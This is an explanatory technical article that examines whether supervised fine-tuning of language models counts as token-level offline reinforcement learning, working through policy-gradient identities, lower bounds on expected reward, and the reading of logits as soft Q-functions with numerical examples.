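# Can supervised fine-tuning of language models be read as offline reinforcement learning at the token level?

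## What are supervised fine-tuning, offline reinforcement learning and the token-level decision process?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model that has already learned to predict text in general. Developers collect demonstrations, each with a prompt and an answer the model should reproduce, and adjust the model until it gives those answers a higher probability. Reinforcement learning developed separately, largely in work on control and games, and doesn't need example answers. Instead, a learner takes actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones.

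Since 2024, several papers have argued that SFT is a kind of offline reinforcement learning, treating the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. If they are right, a large body of theory about value estimates and their errors also applies to SFT, a standard step in training chatbots. That theory could help explain whether fine-tuned models are overconfident, why searching harder for a likely answer can produce a worse one, and how to change the training loss. But the argument depends heavily on exact definitions, which come from two fields that use different words for similar things.

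### Logits, softmax and the SFT loss

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp z(s,a) / Σ_b exp z(s,b)

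Let s be the text so far, a a candidate for the next token, and z(s,a) its logit. Taking logs gives log π(a|s) = z(s,a) − log Σ_b exp z(s,b), where the subtracted term is the log-normaliser. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both terms by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

The SFT loss for a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y₁, …, y_T is the negative log-probability of the answer, token by token:

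L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The loss sums over only the answer tokens. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that developers mask the prompt tokens so that the model learns to respond and not to reconstruct the question. In what is called teacher forcing, the model also receives the demonstration's earlier tokens as context at every position, even if it would have written different ones. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) points out that this follows directly from the loss, because the probability of a whole answer is a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens that came before it in the demonstration.

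Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, and on the logits that gradient is very simple. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write it as the model's probabilities minus a one-hot vector, that is, a vector with 1 at the demonstrated token and 0 everywhere else:

∂L/∂z(s,a) = π(a|s) − 1[a is the demonstrated token]

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the demonstration is "It is Canberra". After "It is", only three tokens have appreciable probability, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The table shows one gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the logits.

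| Token | Logit | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| Canberra | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The step raises the demonstrated token's logit and lowers the others, with the most probable of the other tokens falling most. In a real model, the step changes parameters that all texts share, so the logits follow this pattern only roughly. The upward push equals one minus the token's existing probability, so it would have been 0.335 for a demonstration ending in "Sydney" and 0.910 for "Melbourne". SFT thus makes its largest corrections where the model gave the demonstrated token the lowest probability. This helps the model learn new behaviour but also amplifies mistakes in the data, as Li, He and colleagues stress. The three gradients sum to zero,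 so the average logit stays at 1.

### Text as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, a transition rule for the next state, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One run through the process is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

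Text fits this scheme with little effort. In the token-level MDP, which Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out in the form that most later papers use, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far and the action is the next token. The transition rule appends that token to the text. Nothing about this step is random: once the token is chosen, the next state is settled. The language model is the policy, and the run ends with a special end-of-answer token. The Canberra demonstration becomes a trajectory of four steps:

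| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the prompt | "It" | 0 |
| 1 | the prompt, "It" | "is" | 0 |
| 2 | the prompt, "It is" | "Canberra" | 0 |
| 3 | the prompt, "It is Canberra" | end of answer | 1 |

The text of a demonstration supplies the states, actions and transitions, but the rewards in the last column have to be added. The table uses a common convention for questions with a checkable answer: the reward is 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 at every earlier step. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention for mathematical reasoning with a discount of 1, which makes the return 1 from every step of the trajectory in the table. With a discount of 0.9, the return from the first token would be 0.729 for the same answer and close to 0 for an equally correct solution of 500 tokens, which is one reason to leave discounting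 out.

A state must contain the entire preceding text, because the last token alone isn't enough to judge the next one. For example, nobody could tell from "is" alone whether "Canberra" is a good continuation. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes the same point about its own example. Since each state includes its full history, only one sequence of tokens can lead to it. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, contrasts this with a robot arm, which can reach the same position through many different movements. The states of the token-level MDP therefore form a tree. Once two answers differ in a single token, they stay on separate branches even if every later word is the same, as with "It is Canberra" and "That is Canberra".

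### Policy gradients

How does a learner improve a policy when it has rewards but no model answers? One family of methods works directly on the expected return, J = E[R(τ)], where τ is a trajectory that the current policy produced and R(τ) its return. The gradient of J with respect to the model's parameters is the policy gradient. With no discounting it reads

∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · R(τ) ]

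In practice, the developer samples answers from the model, scores them, and raises the log-probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the score. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average score, and the remainder is called the advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

The policy gradient and the gradient of the SFT loss both contain the term ∇log π, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two side by side in matching notation. They differ in two ways. The policy gradient has a weight R(τ), which has no visible counterpart in plain SFT. It also averages over the model's own answers, while SFT averages over answers from another source.

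### Offline reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning

Offline reinforcement learning also aims for a high-reward policy, but it learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards, without new interaction. "Offline" is often confused with "off-policy". In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "offline" to mean that the dataset is fixed and "off-policy" to mean that the trajectories did not come from the model currently being trained. SFT on a fixed set of human-written answers is both offline and off-policy.

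Many leading offline methods build on Q-learning, according to *Q-SFT* (2024). A Q-function gives the return a learner can expect from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterward. Q-learning estimates this function by reducing the temporal-difference error, the gap between Q(s,a) and r(s,a) + γ max_b Q(s′,b), where s′ is the next state. Repeated updates over the dataset carry information about a reward at the end of a trajectory back to the actions that led to it.

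Behaviour cloning is a much simpler method that trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions and ignores rewards. Suppose a dataset holds 100 answers to the Australia question, 70 of them "Sydney" with reward 0 and 30 "Canberra" with reward 1. A perfect behaviour-cloning policy answers "Sydney" 70 per cent of the time, as in the data. An offline method that uses the rewards should learn to answer "Canberra".

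SFT is behaviour cloning in the token-level MDP, and this is not seriously disputed. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) call imitation learning the common framing of SFT, though they argue that it is incomplete. Blondel and colleagues likewise treat behaviour cloning as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of teacher forcing. SFT also shares the classic weakness of cloning. The model trains on the demonstrator's prefixes but generates from its own, so, as Zhao and colleagues note, supervision may never correct errors that arise only in states the model itself reaches. The dispute is over whether SFT can also be read as offline reinforcement learning when its data contain no rewards.

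### Soft Q and soft V

One more piece of theory is needed, because ordinary reinforcement learning and language models do not quite match. If a policy only has to maximise reward, it can always pick the single best action. A language model spreads its probability over many tokens. The entropy-regularised setting closes this gap by paying the policy for staying spread out. It maximises

E[ Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ]

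where the entropy H = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. (Papers usually multiply the entropy by a temperature, which is 1 here.)

The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is then the future reward plus future entropy expected after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from there. The soft value V(s) is the corresponding quantity for the state before any action. Three equations tie them to the optimal policy π*:

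V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

π*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The middle equation is the soft Bellman equation for deterministic transitions and a discount of 1, with V equal to zero once the answer has ended. The other two come from choosing the probabilities π(a|s) in one state to maximise Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s,a) plus their entropy, with Q held fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) + constant, and the constant must be −V(s) because the probabilities sum to one. *Beyond Imitation* gives this short calculation in an appendix.

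With Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the optimal probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as in the Canberra table before the update. The average Q under those probabilities is 1.575 and the entropy is 0.833. They add up to 2.408, which equals log(e² + e¹ + e⁰). This soft value is higher than the best single Q-value because it adds an entropy bonus to the average Q. Q also includes entropy, through V(s′), although Rafailov and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe it in words as accumulated or total future reward.

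In a general MDP, which can have loops and no fixed end, theorists usually need a discount below 1 to guarantee that these equations have a unique solution. Text generation does not need one, because answers have a maximum length and no state recurs. Blondel and colleagues show that one can therefore solve the equations by starting at the ends of all possible answers and working backwards to the prompt. This would take far too much computation for any real vocabulary, but it proves that a solution exists.

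### Two claims

The statement that SFT is offline reinforcement learning runs together two claims that need separate treatment.

The gradient claim is that the SFT gradient is a policy gradient for some reward. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for this by giving every correct trajectory a return of 1, and conclude that SFT is a special case of the offline reinforcement learning problem. Later that year, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) described SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset with the advantage set to 1. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) makes the same argument with a constant credit of 1 for each of a teacher model's tokens.

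The logit claim is that the trained logits are a Q-function. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) used the notation q(s,a) for a language model's logits before the claim itself appeared. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues argued that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They were studying direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers of which people prefer one, rather than SFT. Zhang and colleagues applied this reading to SFT in 2025 and based a diagnosis of beam search and a new training loss on it. *Beyond Imitation* followed in October 2025 with a more formal version, in which the SFT objective coincides with that of a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations.

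Neither claim implies the other. The gradient claim is about the direction of a training step, while the logit claim is about what the model's logits mean at any point in training. Both claims hold only "for some reward", and that reward need not favour the correct answer. Before its update, the model in the Canberra example put two thirds of its probability on Sydney. By Rafailov and colleagues' argument, its logits were already an optimal soft Q-function for a reward under which "Sydney" is the better continuation.

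## Is the fine-tuning gradient a policy gradient?

A policy gradient is computed on the model's own answers, while SFT uses answers from someone else. Any argument that SFT follows a policy gradient has to account for this difference. One version sets every return to 1 but ignores the difference, another corrects for it exactly with a weight, and a third gives only an inequality. The mathematics is correct in all three, but it supports much weaker conclusions than "SFT is reinforcement learning."

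### Setting the return to 1

Zhang and colleagues begin with an objective in which the states come from the dataset and the model samples an action in each of them. Its gradient is

E_{s∼D, a∼π}[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · R(τ) ]

With a return of 1, R(τ) drops out and the remainder looks almost exactly like SFT. But the paper then writes an SFT objective in which the actions also come from the dataset, without justifying the switch from the model's actions to the demonstrator's.

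The replacement matters a great deal. If the model samples the actions and all of them earn 1, the expected gradient is zero in every state:

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

This uses only ∇log π = ∇π/π and the fact that probabilities sum to 1. In the Canberra example, sampling "Canberra" pushes its logit up by 0.755, and sampling either of the other cities pushes it down by 0.245. The model samples "Canberra" 24.5 per cent of the time and another city 75.5 per cent of the time, so the pushes cancel on average. They should cancel, because a reward that is the same for every city gives no basis for making one more likely than another.

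If instead only "Canberra" gets a reward of 1, the average push on the three logits is 0.245 times the SFT push: −0.163 for Sydney, 0.185 for Canberra and −0.022 for Melbourne. So with one prompt and one correct token, SFT moves the logits in the same direction as the policy gradient, but by a larger step.

This agreement fails when a question has several good answers. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 40 per cent of the time, a correct answer B 10 per cent of the time and a wrong answer otherwise, and the demonstration is B. If, for simplicity, we treat each whole answer as a single choice with its own logit, the policy gradient on that logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.5 here.

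| Answer | Probability | Reward | Policy-gradient push | SFT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| B (demonstrated) | 0.1 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.90 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The policy gradient mostly reinforces A, the correct answer the model already tends to give, whereas SFT lowers A's probability almost as strongly as it lowers the wrong answer's.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, are more open about the substitution. They split the policy gradient into a part from the model's correct answers and a part from its incorrect ones. To get SFT, they set the chance of a correct answer to 1, which removes the second part, and replace the model's own correct answers with the demonstration. They say the result is "not an algebraic identity".

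In an appendix, however, they describe SFT as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 and a baseline of zero, and blame the missing baseline for wasted updates on questions the model has already mastered. But a baseline has a different effect in SFT. In reinforcement learning, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples. It generally doesn't average to zero over a dataset's answers. A baseline of b therefore multiplies the gradient from a demonstration by 1 − b, which amounts to changing the learning rate for that question, and a baseline of 1 stops training on it.

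Wen and colleagues' method multiplies each demonstration's loss by one minus the model's current success rate on the question. If the model already gives the demonstrated text a probability near 1, the SFT gradient is close to zero and the extra factor hardly matters. The factor matters when the model reliably solves the problem in different words from the demonstration. One may well want to imitate less in that case, but that doesn't follow from the policy-gradient formula.

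A more careful version of the return-of-one reading drops the claim about expected return. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) writes the objective as a reward-weighted log-likelihood, Σ μ(τ)R(τ) log π(τ), summed over trajectories with positive reward, where μ is the distribution that produced the data. SFT is the case in which all those rewards are 1 and μ is fixed and independent of the model. The paper notes that without negative examples, the objective encourages the model to stay close to μ. In *Q&A 3*, slides for a post-training course, Lambert similarly calls SFT on curated answers the "all-positive" special case of the reinforcement-learning update. He stresses that this case lacks a push against the model's own below-average answers.

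A developer can run SFT with policy-gradient code by feeding it demonstrations and a constant weight of 1, whether the actions are tokens or whole answers. This doesn't guarantee that the update increases expected reward.

### The inverse-probability identity

Importance sampling is a way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Each sample gets a weight equal to the ratio of its probabilities under the two. *On the Generalization of SFT* uses this to keep track of the switch from the model's answers to the demonstrator's. For a prompt x with demonstrated answer y*,

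∇log π(y*|x) = E_{y∼π}[ (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The left side is the SFT update. The right side is a policy gradient over answers sampled from the model, with a weight of 1/π and a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else. The two sides are equal because the expectation is a sum over answers in which each term is multiplied by the answer's probability π(y|x). The reward makes every term zero except the one for the demonstration y*, where the probability cancels the weight.

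The paper's diagnosis of SFT, however, treats 1/π as if it were still there after the cancellation. It argues that when the model gives the demonstration a low probability, the weight becomes huge and causes "disproportionately large gradients and training instability". Suppose the demonstration has a probability of 0.001. Estimating the right-hand side by sampling from the model would take about 1,000 answers per match, and the gradient of each match would be multiplied by 1,000. The product of reward and weight would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 999, so the estimate would be very noisy. SFT avoids this variance because it reads y* from the dataset and gives it a weight of 1. The remaining randomness comes from which demonstrations land in which batch.

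The SFT gradient on the logits, probabilities minus a one-hot vector, also shows how large an update can get. If the demonstrated token has probability p, its own entry is p − 1, and the other entries sum to 1 − p. The sum of their squares can't exceed (1 − p)², so

norm of the logit gradient ≤ √2 · (1 − p) ≤ √2

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Weight 1/π | Largest possible norm of the logit gradient |
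|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.27 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.41 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1.41 |

Zhang and colleagues derive the same gradient using an intermediate expression with π in the denominator, but their final result is a difference between two numbers from 0 to 1. The denominator cancels because the derivative of a small softmax probability is also small. To get the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, one multiplies by the derivatives of the logits with respect to those parameters, which can be large for other reasons but contain no factor of 1/π.

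If the model gives every token of a 500-token demonstration a probability of 0.5, 1/π for the whole answer is about 3 × 10^150, yet the SFT gradient is a sum of 500 terms, each with a logit norm of at most 0.71.

The complaint still has some merit, since SFT does push hardest on unlikely tokens, including mistakes. By the bound in the table, a one-in-a-million token can get a push about ten times that of a token with probability 0.9. The factor 1/π is also the actual ratio of the SFT gradient to the policy gradient for an exact-match reward, but it is large because the policy gradient vanishes. Training the 500-token answer with an exact-match reward would multiply its gradient by roughly 3 × 10^−151 and teach the model nothing. That policy gradient therefore seems a poor standard for calling the SFT gradient excessive.

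*On the Generalization of SFT* calls its reinforcement-learning description solely a "theoretical lens". The training method it proposes, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), could work for reasons unrelated to variance, so a gain in accuracy from DFT wouldn't confirm the paper's explanation based on exploding weights.

Later papers repeat that account. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute "unbounded variance" to the implicit reward as π approaches zero. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, restate the identity and infer two flaws from it, "gradient explosion" and "single-path dependency". The bound above also applies to the explosion claim. Gan and colleagues report much more volatile training when they remove their cap on the weights of unlikely tokens. But their runs mix one demonstration per question with three answers from a teacher model and four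 from the model itself, and some of these answers get negative advantages. Plain SFT has no negative advantages, so the volatility is weak evidence about it.

Single-path dependency is a better criticism. With one demonstration per question, SFT gives no credit to a different correct answer, such as answer A. This follows from the exact-match reward and does not depend on 1/π.

In a single state, saying that SFT is a policy gradient for some reward means very little, because any set of pushes g(a) on the logits that sum to zero is a policy gradient for the reward r(a) = g(a)/π(a). The average of this reward under the policy is Σ_a g(a) = 0, so the push on each action is π(a)r(a) = g(a). For the SFT pushes, this reward is 1/π − 1 for the demonstrated token and −1 for every other token, which is the reward from the identity up to a constant. A procedure that reversed the SFT pushes, training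 the model to avoid every demonstrated token, would also be a policy gradient, for the negative of this reward.

The implicit reward also changes whenever the model does. No fixed reward can replace it throughout training, because expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities and the SFT objective is logarithmic. This difference affects what the model learns. Suppose 100 demonstrations answer the same prompt, 70 with A and 30 with B, and both answers are good. The log-likelihood is highest when the model copies the 70–30 split, while the expected exact-match reward, 0.7π(A) + 0.3π(B), is highest when the model always answers A.

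The paper derives its identity for whole answers and then moves to tokens, citing numerical instability and common practice. The move is harmless for SFT itself, since the same cancellation works at each demonstrated prefix. But the token-level version describes a collection of one-step problems. At each prefix the model picks one token, gets a reward of 1 if it matches the demonstrated token, and stops. Earlier tokens get no credit for a reward at the end of the answer, and assigning that credit is much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult.

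### A lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, ask for less than equality and get a more useful result. A reference policy π_ref, which may be a person or another model, produces a pool of answers. A filter keeps those that earn a reward of 1 and discards those that earn 0. Let u = π(τ)/π_ref(τ) be the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a whole answer. As long as the reference could have produced anything the model can, the model's expected reward is

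J = E_ref[ u · R(τ) ]

For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Substituting gives

J ≥ E_ref[ (1 + log u) · R(τ) ] = E_ref[ R(τ) log π(τ) ] + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the model. Since R is 0 or 1, the remaining term is c, the share of answers that passed the filter, times the log-likelihood of those answers, which is the SFT objective on the curated data.

The quality of the bound depends entirely on u:

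| Ratio u | Contribution to expected reward | Contribution to the bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.39 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.30 | 1.40 |

At u = 1 the two sides have the same value and the same slope. So if the current model produced the answers, the first SFT step on those that passed the filter is a true policy-gradient step. A developer who samples from the model, filters the answers, takes a step and samples again is doing reinforcement learning by any reasonable definition. Qin and Springenberg interpret the ReST family of methods, which repeatedly train a model on its own filtered answers, as optimising this bound over and over.

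The bound still gives a guarantee further from the reference. It equals the expected reward J when the model matches π_ref, so if training starts there, any rise in the bound means that J has risen by at least as much. This guarantee applies to the average over all answers the reference might produce, not to a small training set, whose likelihood a model can raise by memorising it. Neither of the other two arguments gives a comparable guarantee.

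In much of ordinary SFT, though, the demonstrations come from people or a stronger model, and the ratio u for a whole answer multiplies small differences over hundreds of tokens. If the model gives each of 500 tokens just 1 per cent less probability than the source did, u is 0.0066 and the answer contributes −4.03 to the bound. A negative bound is uninformative, because expected reward can't be negative here. In their language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg used the model they were about to train as the reference, because a Gemini model had written the reasoning traces and its probabilities were unavailable. This makes u equal to 1 at the start by definition.

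Without its additive constant, the inequality is trivial. Zhu and colleagues omit the constant and state the result as J ≥ c · E[log π(τ)], with the expectation over the demonstrations. This holds for every language model, trained or not, because log-probabilities of text are never positive and this J is never negative. Qin and Springenberg also omit the constant from the final formula in their main text, but they keep it in their appendix.

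The filter is just as important. If every answer in the pool counts as a success, J is 1 for all policies, so there is nothing to improve. Maximising the bound then only brings the model closer to π_ref.

Qin and Springenberg use a bandit, a problem with a single choice, to show how a loose bound can lead to a suboptimal policy. The left arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right arm always gives 1, and the reference policy picks between them at random. After filtering, the data contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so the SFT policy pulls right two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, compared with 3/4 for the reference policy and 1 for always pulling right. The bound rises from 0.75 for the reference policy to 0.79 for the SFT policy, but falls to 0.64 for a policy that pulls right 90 per cent of the time, even though that policy's average reward is 0.95.

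This example depends on luck, however, because left pulls stay in the data only when they happened to be rewarded. A reliable checker for a maths problem gives the same answer the same reward every time. Suppose the reference solves a problem 25 per cent of the time and SFT fits the filtered answers perfectly. Every answer the model now gives is correct, with u = 4, so expected reward is 1 while the bound is only 0.25 × 2.39, or about 0.60. The policy is optimal even though the bound is loose, so a loose bound alone is no reason to expect poor results from SFT. Better reasons are noisy rewards and traces that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

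The ratio u and the score R both apply to complete answers, so the guarantee does too. It doesn't establish which tokens in a successful solution deserved the credit.

### Reward-weighted regression and GOLD

Qin and Springenberg trace the bound to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and to reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal applied to robot control in 2007. Reward-weighted regression fits a policy by supervised learning, weighting each recorded trajectory by its reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, it imitates only the successful trajectories. Kober and Peters published a related algorithm in 2008. In 2016, Le Roux derived both methods from a general lower bound and extended them to an iterative scheme.

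For text, the closest precedent is GOLD, a training method introduced in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020). The paper treats text generation as offline reinforcement learning, with the same states and actions as the token-level MDP. The simplest of its three rewards is 1 at the end of any demonstrated sequence and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same setup and reward five years later, but the method Pang and He arrived at was not SFT.

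The difference lies in how they handled the switch to the dataset's actions. A correct off-policy gradient weights each token by the product of π/π_b over all steps so far, where π_b is the demonstrator's policy. Pang and He found this product sensitive to training settings and slow to converge, so they kept only the ratio for the current token. This makes the estimate biased. It corresponds to states from the data and actions from the model, exactly the mixture in Zhang and colleagues' starting objective. They also didn't know π_b. They gave each of the N demonstrations a probability of 1/N and treated the denominator as a constant, which leaves

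∇J ≈ Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) · Q̂(s,a)

summed over the tokens of the demonstrations, with Q̂ the return from that token on. Under the simplest reward and no discounting, Q̂ is 1 everywhere, and the formula is the SFT gradient with an additional factor of π(a|s) on every token. Setting the return to 1 doesn't remove this factor. It would be constant if the model gave every demonstrated token the same probability, which no real model does. *On the Generalization of SFT* faults GOLD for the "restrictive 1/N assumption", yet DFT multiplies each token's loss by the same probability.

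Pang and He's experiments show that the factor changes what the model learns. They trained an older type of network to generate questions about a passage and measured BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text, and perplexity, which is lower when the model gives held-out text a higher probability. Maximum likelihood, the objective that SFT uses, reached a BLEU of 14.23 and a perplexity of 29.25. GOLD with the simplest reward reached a BLEU of 14.96 and a perplexity of 110.58. Their best variant, whose reward came from the probabilities of a model trained by maximum likelihood, reached a BLEU of 16.10 and a perplexity of 158.45. On news summaries, the simplest reward barely changed the overlap scores but raised perplexity from 20.11 to 133.10. These large differences in perplexity show that SFT and this offline policy gradient are different methods.

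Pang and He explain the contrast in terms of recall and precision. Maximum likelihood requires the model to give some probability to everything people wrote, while the expected-reward objective requires only that the model's outputs be good. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) later compared GOLD with other methods and found that it had the highest repetition rate and the lowest diversity. The paper reports that GOLD's objective fails when one input has many valid outputs in the data. The 70–30 example fails for the same reason, because an objective linear in probability is maximized by putting all the probability on the most common answer. The logarithm in the SFT loss prevents this.

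## Are the logits of a fine-tuned model a Q-function?

The logits of a fine-tuned model can be read as a Q-function because a language model's softmax has the same form as the soft-optimal policy, exp(Q − V), with the logits as Q and the log-normaliser as V. Under this reading, the model is the optimal policy of some decision problem. But demonstrations determine much less than a Q-function, so the matching form doesn't show that SFT has learned a value function from data without rewards.

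### Every language model is optimal for some reward

The matching formulas alone mean little, because any list of numbers has a softmax. To be Q-values, the logits must also satisfy the soft Bellman equation, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), for some reward r. Rafailov and colleagues get that reward by putting the logits z in place of Q and solving the equation for r. Leaving out the reference model that they also include, this gives

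r(s,a) = z(s,a) − V(s′)

where V(s′) is zero if the token a ends the answer. The Bellman equation now holds by construction, which is why they can say that a language model is "always" an optimal soft Q-function for some reward. The construction never mentions training. It works just as well for a network with random weights, or for one fine-tuned on wrong answers. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

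They also prove that two different rewards can't share a Q-function. If they did, we could work backwards from the ends of all answers to the first token where the rewards differ. The rewards after that token are the same, so V(s′) is the same too, and the two Q-values must differ by as much as the rewards do, which contradicts the assumption. The proof relies on the tree structure of the token-level MDP.

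"From r to Q*" studies direct preference optimisation, in which the implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), where π is the trained model, π_ref is a reference model and β is the temperature. The paper colours the tokens of several summaries of Reddit posts by this reward, and the low values fall on factual errors, such as a salary offer of "250k" where the post had 38k. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of examples and from a model that had learned from human preferences. SFT has no such information about bad answers.

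### Scoring whole answers and scoring tokens

In December 2025, Blondel and colleagues derived the same formula from probability theory, in a paper later accepted at ICML 2026. They compare language models with energy-based models, which give each complete answer y to a prompt x a single score R(x,y) and make its probability proportional to exp R(x,y). An energy-based model normalises once, over all possible answers, whereas a language model normalises at every token.

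If the score of an answer is a sum of token rewards r, the language model with the same distribution over answers has the logits

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

and the inverse map is r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s′), as before. To see that the distributions agree, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in an answer:

Σ_t [q(s_t,y_t) − V(s_t)] = Σ_t r(s_t,y_t) − V(x)

Every V after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the total implicit reward of an answer is its log-probability plus V(x), which depends only on the prompt. Since each map undoes the other, there is a bijection between reward functions and sets of logits. Getting rewards from logits takes little computation, unlike getting logits from rewards.

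Paired rewards and logits give the same distribution over answers, so they also give the same supervised loss on any set of demonstrations. The lowest loss over all possible logits therefore equals the lowest loss over all possible rewards, and if one member of a pair reaches it, so does the other. Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token training does not in itself prevent a model from looking ahead. In the paper's lay summary, a perfect next-word predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance".

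This lookahead is a familiar fact about probability. To give token A the right probability, a model has to account for every answer that begins with A. V(s′) does this by adding up how likely the demonstrators are to write each continuation, so if many of them go on to make the same mistake, that mistake contributes too.

The equivalence also assumes that each token in each state has its own freely adjustable logit and that optimisation succeeds. For cases where these assumptions don't hold, Blondel and colleagues bound the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two answer distributions by 2T times the largest logit error, where T is the maximum answer length. The KL divergence is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two distributions assign to an answer, and it is zero when they agree. With a maximum length of 500 tokens and a largest logit error of 0.01, the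 bound is 10, which is too large to guarantee much.

Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on tiny Transformers, including one setting with 8 possible tokens and sequences of length 4, where they could sum over all 4,096 sequences. The two kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, and the language model's logits approached those the map predicted. They had to subtract the mean from each set of logits before comparing them, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. When they used a target distribution that put almost all its probability on one sequence, the answer distributions converged but the logits didn't, even after this centring.

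SFT data often contain only one demonstrated answer per prompt. In that case, the loss keeps falling as the demonstrated token's logit grows relative to the others, so no finite logits minimize it. The size of the gap between the logits depends on when training stops.

### The constant that no probability reveals

The shift that Blondel and colleagues removed by centring matters a great deal when reading rewards from the logits. For example, a model might first generate either token A or token B, where B ends the answer. After A, it generates C or D, and either one ends the answer. The logits are ln 3 for A and 0 for B, C and D.

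The model picks A with probability 3/4, then C or D with probability 1/2 each. The soft value after A is ln(e⁰ + e⁰) = ln 2, or 0.693, so the implicit reward of A is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405. B's is 0. Now add a constant to the logits of both C and D:

| | Nothing added | 0.405 added | 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Probability of C after A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft value after A | 0.693 | 1.099 | 1.693 |
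| Implicit reward of A | 0.405 | 0 | −0.595 |
| Implicit reward of C, and of D | 0 | 0.405 | 1 |
| Implicit reward of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for A then C | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.405 |

In the first column, A earns all the reward and C earns none. In the second, it is the other way round. In the third, A looks worse than B, even though the model still picks it three times as often. No set of demonstrations could distinguish these columns, because all three models assign the same probability to any given answer and therefore have the same SFT loss.

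Reinforcement learning has a name for this kind of change. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, one assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward by

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds Φ(s) to the reward of the token that leads to state s and subtracts it from the reward of the next token. Over a complete answer, everything cancels except Φ at the start and the end, so the ranking of answers to the same prompt and the optimal policy don't change. Adding a constant c(s) to all logits in state s is shaping with Φ(s) = −c(s). In the table's last column, Φ is −1 after A and zero elsewhere, so A's reward falls by 1 and the next token's rises by 1.

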